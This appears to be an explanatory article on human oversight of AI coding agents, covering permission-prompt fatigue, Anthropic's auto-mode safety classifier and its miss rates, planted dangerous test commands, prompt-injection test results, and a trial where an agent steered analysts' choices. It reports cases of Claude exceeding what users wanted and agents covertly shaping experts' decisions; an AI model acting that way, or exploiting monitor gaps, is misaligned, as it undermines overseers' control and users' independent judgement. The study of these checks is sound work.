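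Before a larger task, Claude Code can present a written plan for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Some of the difference is a matter of taste, since a harmless plan may still not be what the user wanted. But plans also suit human attention better, because one plan covers many later commands and unsatisfactory plans are common enough that the low-prevalence effect should matter much less. A developer who spends 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts a day uses 100 minutes, enough to review ten plans for ten minutes each.

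Plans also cover the decisions that people mostly make themselves. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. They make only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. People answering permission prompts are therefore judging the kind of decision they mostly leave to the agent.

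There is some evidence that a plan review could catch some mistakes early, but would miss most of them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the median run, the original error came 18% of the way through, long before the visible failure. But only 37 of the 95 errors arose while the agents were defining or planning the task. The rest arose later, such as when an agent carried out a step or misread a result, so approving a good plan would not have prevented them. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, not coding tasks.

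### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic published its figures in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with *auto mode*, in which a second AI program judges each command. This program allows commands that look safe and blocks those that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When a command is blocked, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user.

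A research vendor recruited the 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing harmful could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

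Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers had refused the 116 commands that auto mode missed at their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16 of them. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how many commands get past both checks.

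The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. In any case, fatigue accounts for few of the misses. If everyone had done as well as those tested early in a session, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143.

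Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. The testers were not working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose and little idea of what was normal for the project. A developer who could lose a week's work would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated. The 13.6% may not apply to professionals working in their own code, but they would have to do more than six times as well to match auto mode.

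Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that would lower auto mode's percentage without preventing any harm.

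An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is less favourable to the software. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, auto mode missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch such actions. The post says that for someone who already approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Anthropic has since strengthened the check but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

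In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post about the August announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't make people behave safely. But he points out that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models at the time in auto mode. By the rule of three, that puts the success rate below about 0.4%. However, the 720 attacks were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeats tend to turn out the same way, the limit is closer to 4%.

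### Planted test cases

The vendor's method of hiding test cases with known answers among real ones could work in any organisation that reviews many decisions. Airport screening, an older example, inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, planted cases helped people find real targets. Unlike approval rates, they can also measure how often a reviewer catches the cases that should be caught.

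Once a company knows the catch rate, it can estimate how much its reviewers miss. If they stop *k* dangerous commands in a month and catch a share *c* of the planted ones, the number of dangerous commands they missed is about

*k*(1 − *c*)/*c*

If reviewers stop 30 commands and *c* is 13.6%, they missed about 190. Without planted commands, the company would know only about the 30 and any others that caused visible damage. The estimate assumes that planted commands are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are more obvious, the company will overestimate its reviewers.

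Planting one command per person is enough to measure a large group's catch rate but gives almost no information about an individual's. Even a developer who catches six of 20 planted commands could have a true catch rate anywhere from 12% to 54%, while for a team that catches 60 of 200, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%. If ten developers each see 100 prompts a day and one prompt in 50 is planted, the team will produce 200 results in ten working days. The planted prompts would make up 2% of their reviewing, far less than the one trial in six that Becker and colleagues planted.

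The company should plant the commands at random times, including late in the day, and make sure that approving one has no effect. It should also count how often developers refuse harmless commands, because otherwise a developer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Developers who use agents a lot tend to stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work before it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

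Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how much trouble these users catch. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons have more to do with getting the work done than with preventing damage. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after twenty.

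A person also can't interrupt a command in time if it deletes a database in a second. Such commands seem to be rare. In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies had built with its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones, and a person could spend six minutes reviewing each, or 48 minutes in total. That would be a much better use of attention than answering 1,000 prompts, as long as the software can identify the irreversible actions.

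*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the result. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Relying on tests saves a lot of time, but tests cover only the situations that someone thought of. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have overlooked the same situation in both the code and the tests.

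### A reviewer who gets tired

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call it *approval fatigue* when people approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. They point out that the user of an agent has to both get the task done and supervise the agent. A pathologist who rechecks a smear only has to review. They also argue that people who rely on agents lose the skills they need to supervise them, or never acquire them.

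Proposed remedies include rotating reviewers, training people to recognise fatigue, and adding friction at important moments to make users stop and think. Anthropic's study suggests that rotation alone would help little, because even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Friction may work better if it is rare, since users do seem to think about plans, which come up less often than commands. In laboratory studies, however, forced delays have not eliminated the low-prevalence effect.

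If reviewers tire, showing them more decisions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A program gives each action a risk score and then either allows it or sends it to a person. After *n* reviews, the chance that the person stops a dangerous action is

*r*(*n*) = 1 − 0.02(*n* − *C*), but never more than 1 or less than 0.2

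where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, catches 60% of dangerous ones by the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onward. Each harmless action the program sends brings the reviewer closer to that point. But if it sends too few, it lets dangerous ones through itself.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if it sends everything |
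|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, and he acknowledges that the main result follows from that assumption. The curve also leaves out rest, so the simulated reviewer never recovers.

The percentages are unsuitable as settings for real use, partly because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions. By his own labels, 83 of the 125 needed approval or should never have run. Nearly all actions in ordinary work are harmless, so the safest share to send for review would probably be much smaller. His labels are also debatable. When he had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the most relaxed called 87 of the actions safe and the most cautious only 45.

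The testers in Anthropic's study got worse with more prompts, as Turan's model predicts, but they started at about 17% instead of 100%. Changing how many actions such reviewers see can't achieve much. Turan's program also can't block anything by itself, so a person has to review even the most obvious dangers. Auto mode can block these without human review.

A trial with real analysts supports sorting decisions before people review them. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that handles emails employees have reported as possible scams. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many genuine scams per minute as those who didn't, and their verdicts were more accurate. Part of the gain came from the agent putting the likeliest scams first, and part from its explanations. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial did not measure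 fatigue.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A refused command is a visible disagreement, but many important decisions in a piece of work have no wrong answer for a reviewer to catch. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume the expert still makes those decisions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, published in October 2026 as *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

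Fifty professional analysts were asked to use Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. Each analyst had to make four choices along the way, such as whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. Each choice had two defensible options. A coin flip, which the analysts didn't know about, decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

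Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A rate of 50% would have meant that the agent had no influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts may therefore not have had an opinion to give up. But when an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

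Following advice isn't necessarily a mistake when both options are reasonable, but these choices affected the answer. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each one could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, while the cooperative wanted to continue the programme only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been chance (17 points, p = 0.069). But the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That second analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

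The trial probably exaggerates the effect in some ways. The researchers had told the agent to take a side, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. There was only one task, with invented data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started. But an agent with no instructions to favour anything isn't neutral either. It chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If two analysts use the same agent, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because the agent may have steered both of them the same way.

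Experience probably does not protect people from this kind of influence. Almost a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less, but 65% had a higher degree or at least six years' experience. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years in the job valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it and the professionals mostly did not. Experience did help radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resist wrong suggestions about mammograms, perhaps because their expertise could reveal the error. Expertise offers less protection when an AI agent suggests one of two reasonable options.

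According to KIberblick, the researchers conclude that a signature on a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgement. Asking the signer won't settle the matter, because people's own accounts don't fully show how much the AI influenced them (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A simple precaution is to write down a preference before consulting the agent, similar to the blind reading in the GEMINI study. This takes little effort for four choices in an hour but would be impractical for 200 commands a day.

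### Senior sign-off and the review queue

Software teams already use experienced people's judgement through code review. A developer submits a change to the shared code as a *pull request*, and a colleague reviews it before anyone merges it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer, but Amazon denies this.

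*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both the Financial Times's account and Amazon's response. The Financial Times cited an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, told staff that the website's availability had "not been good recently", and an internal briefing about a "trend of incidents" that affected many systems and involved, among other factors, "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon told Fortune that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

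The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the requirement as fact and doesn't mention the denial. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the email. Either way, the incident is poor evidence that AI-written code caused the outages or that senior sign-off would have prevented them.

Requiring senior sign-off is attractive because some mistakes take experience to recognise. In Anthropic (2025), a survey of the company's own engineers, a security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might propose. But senior engineers have limited time, and agents increase the number of changes. When Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, the number of changes merged per engineer per day rose by 67%. Dhanorkar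 and colleagues cite a study in which organisations using Cursor's agent merged 26% more changes.

The table shows what this could mean for a senior engineer who only reviews the work of eight others. It assumes that each of the eight initially produces one change a day, that a review takes 20 minutes on average and that the senior engineer has 360 usable minutes a day. The waiting times come from the queueing formula for a single reviewer.

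| Increase in changes | Changes per day | Review time needed | Average time until a review is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 160 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 26% | 10 | 202 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 67% | 13 | 267 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 100% | 16 | 320 minutes | 3 hours |

When review work increases by two-thirds, the wait more than doubles, and most senior engineers also have their own work. Reviews may take longer too. Some of Anthropic's engineers said Claude's code took extra effort to understand because they hadn't written it. Under pressure, a senior engineer may read less of each change and approve too much, as patent examiners seem to have done when promotion left them less time for each application.

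A rule based on AI use would also be a poor way to choose which changes need senior review. If nearly everyone uses AI, seniors would have to review nearly every change by junior and mid-level engineers, including spelling corrections, while a senior engineer's risky change to the payment system would be exempt. Choosing changes by what they could damage would make better use of seniors' time.

### Where future senior reviewers come from

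Any arrangement that relies on senior people needs enough of them. Engineers usually become senior by writing code, making mistakes and asking more experienced colleagues for help. In the 2025 survey, some of Anthropic's engineers said these opportunities were shrinking. People now took their questions to Claude first, and one engineer noted that junior colleagues came with questions less often. Others feared losing the deeper skills they needed to write and critique code. The colonoscopy evidence that experts lose skill after using AI is weak, but juniors could be at greater risk because they have less skill to begin with.

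Companies may also be hiring fewer juniors to train. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies may not be typical, since they are Anthropic's customers. The reduced hiring also may not have affected their most junior posts.

If companies do hire fewer juniors, the effect on review will take years to appear. Suppose a company hires 20 junior engineers a year and a quarter of them become senior after eight years. Its five promotions a year replace the five senior engineers who leave each year. If it halves its junior hiring, it will still promote five people a year for the next eight years from the juniors it has already hired. After that it will promote two or three a year while five leave. It could recruit senior engineers from competitors, but that doesn't help if the competitors have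 cut junior hiring too.

AI could also reduce the shortage. Some engineers in Anthropic's survey said it helped them learn faster, and one senior engineer thought it made juniors bolder in the projects they took on. Better automated checks might leave less for senior people to review. But someone still has to judge whether those checks work, and a company that starts training more people to do this only when it needs them will wait years for them. A company could keep some work for juniors to do without an agent and have them review changes alongside a senior engineer. This would take some of the senior engineer's time now, when the review queue is already growing.
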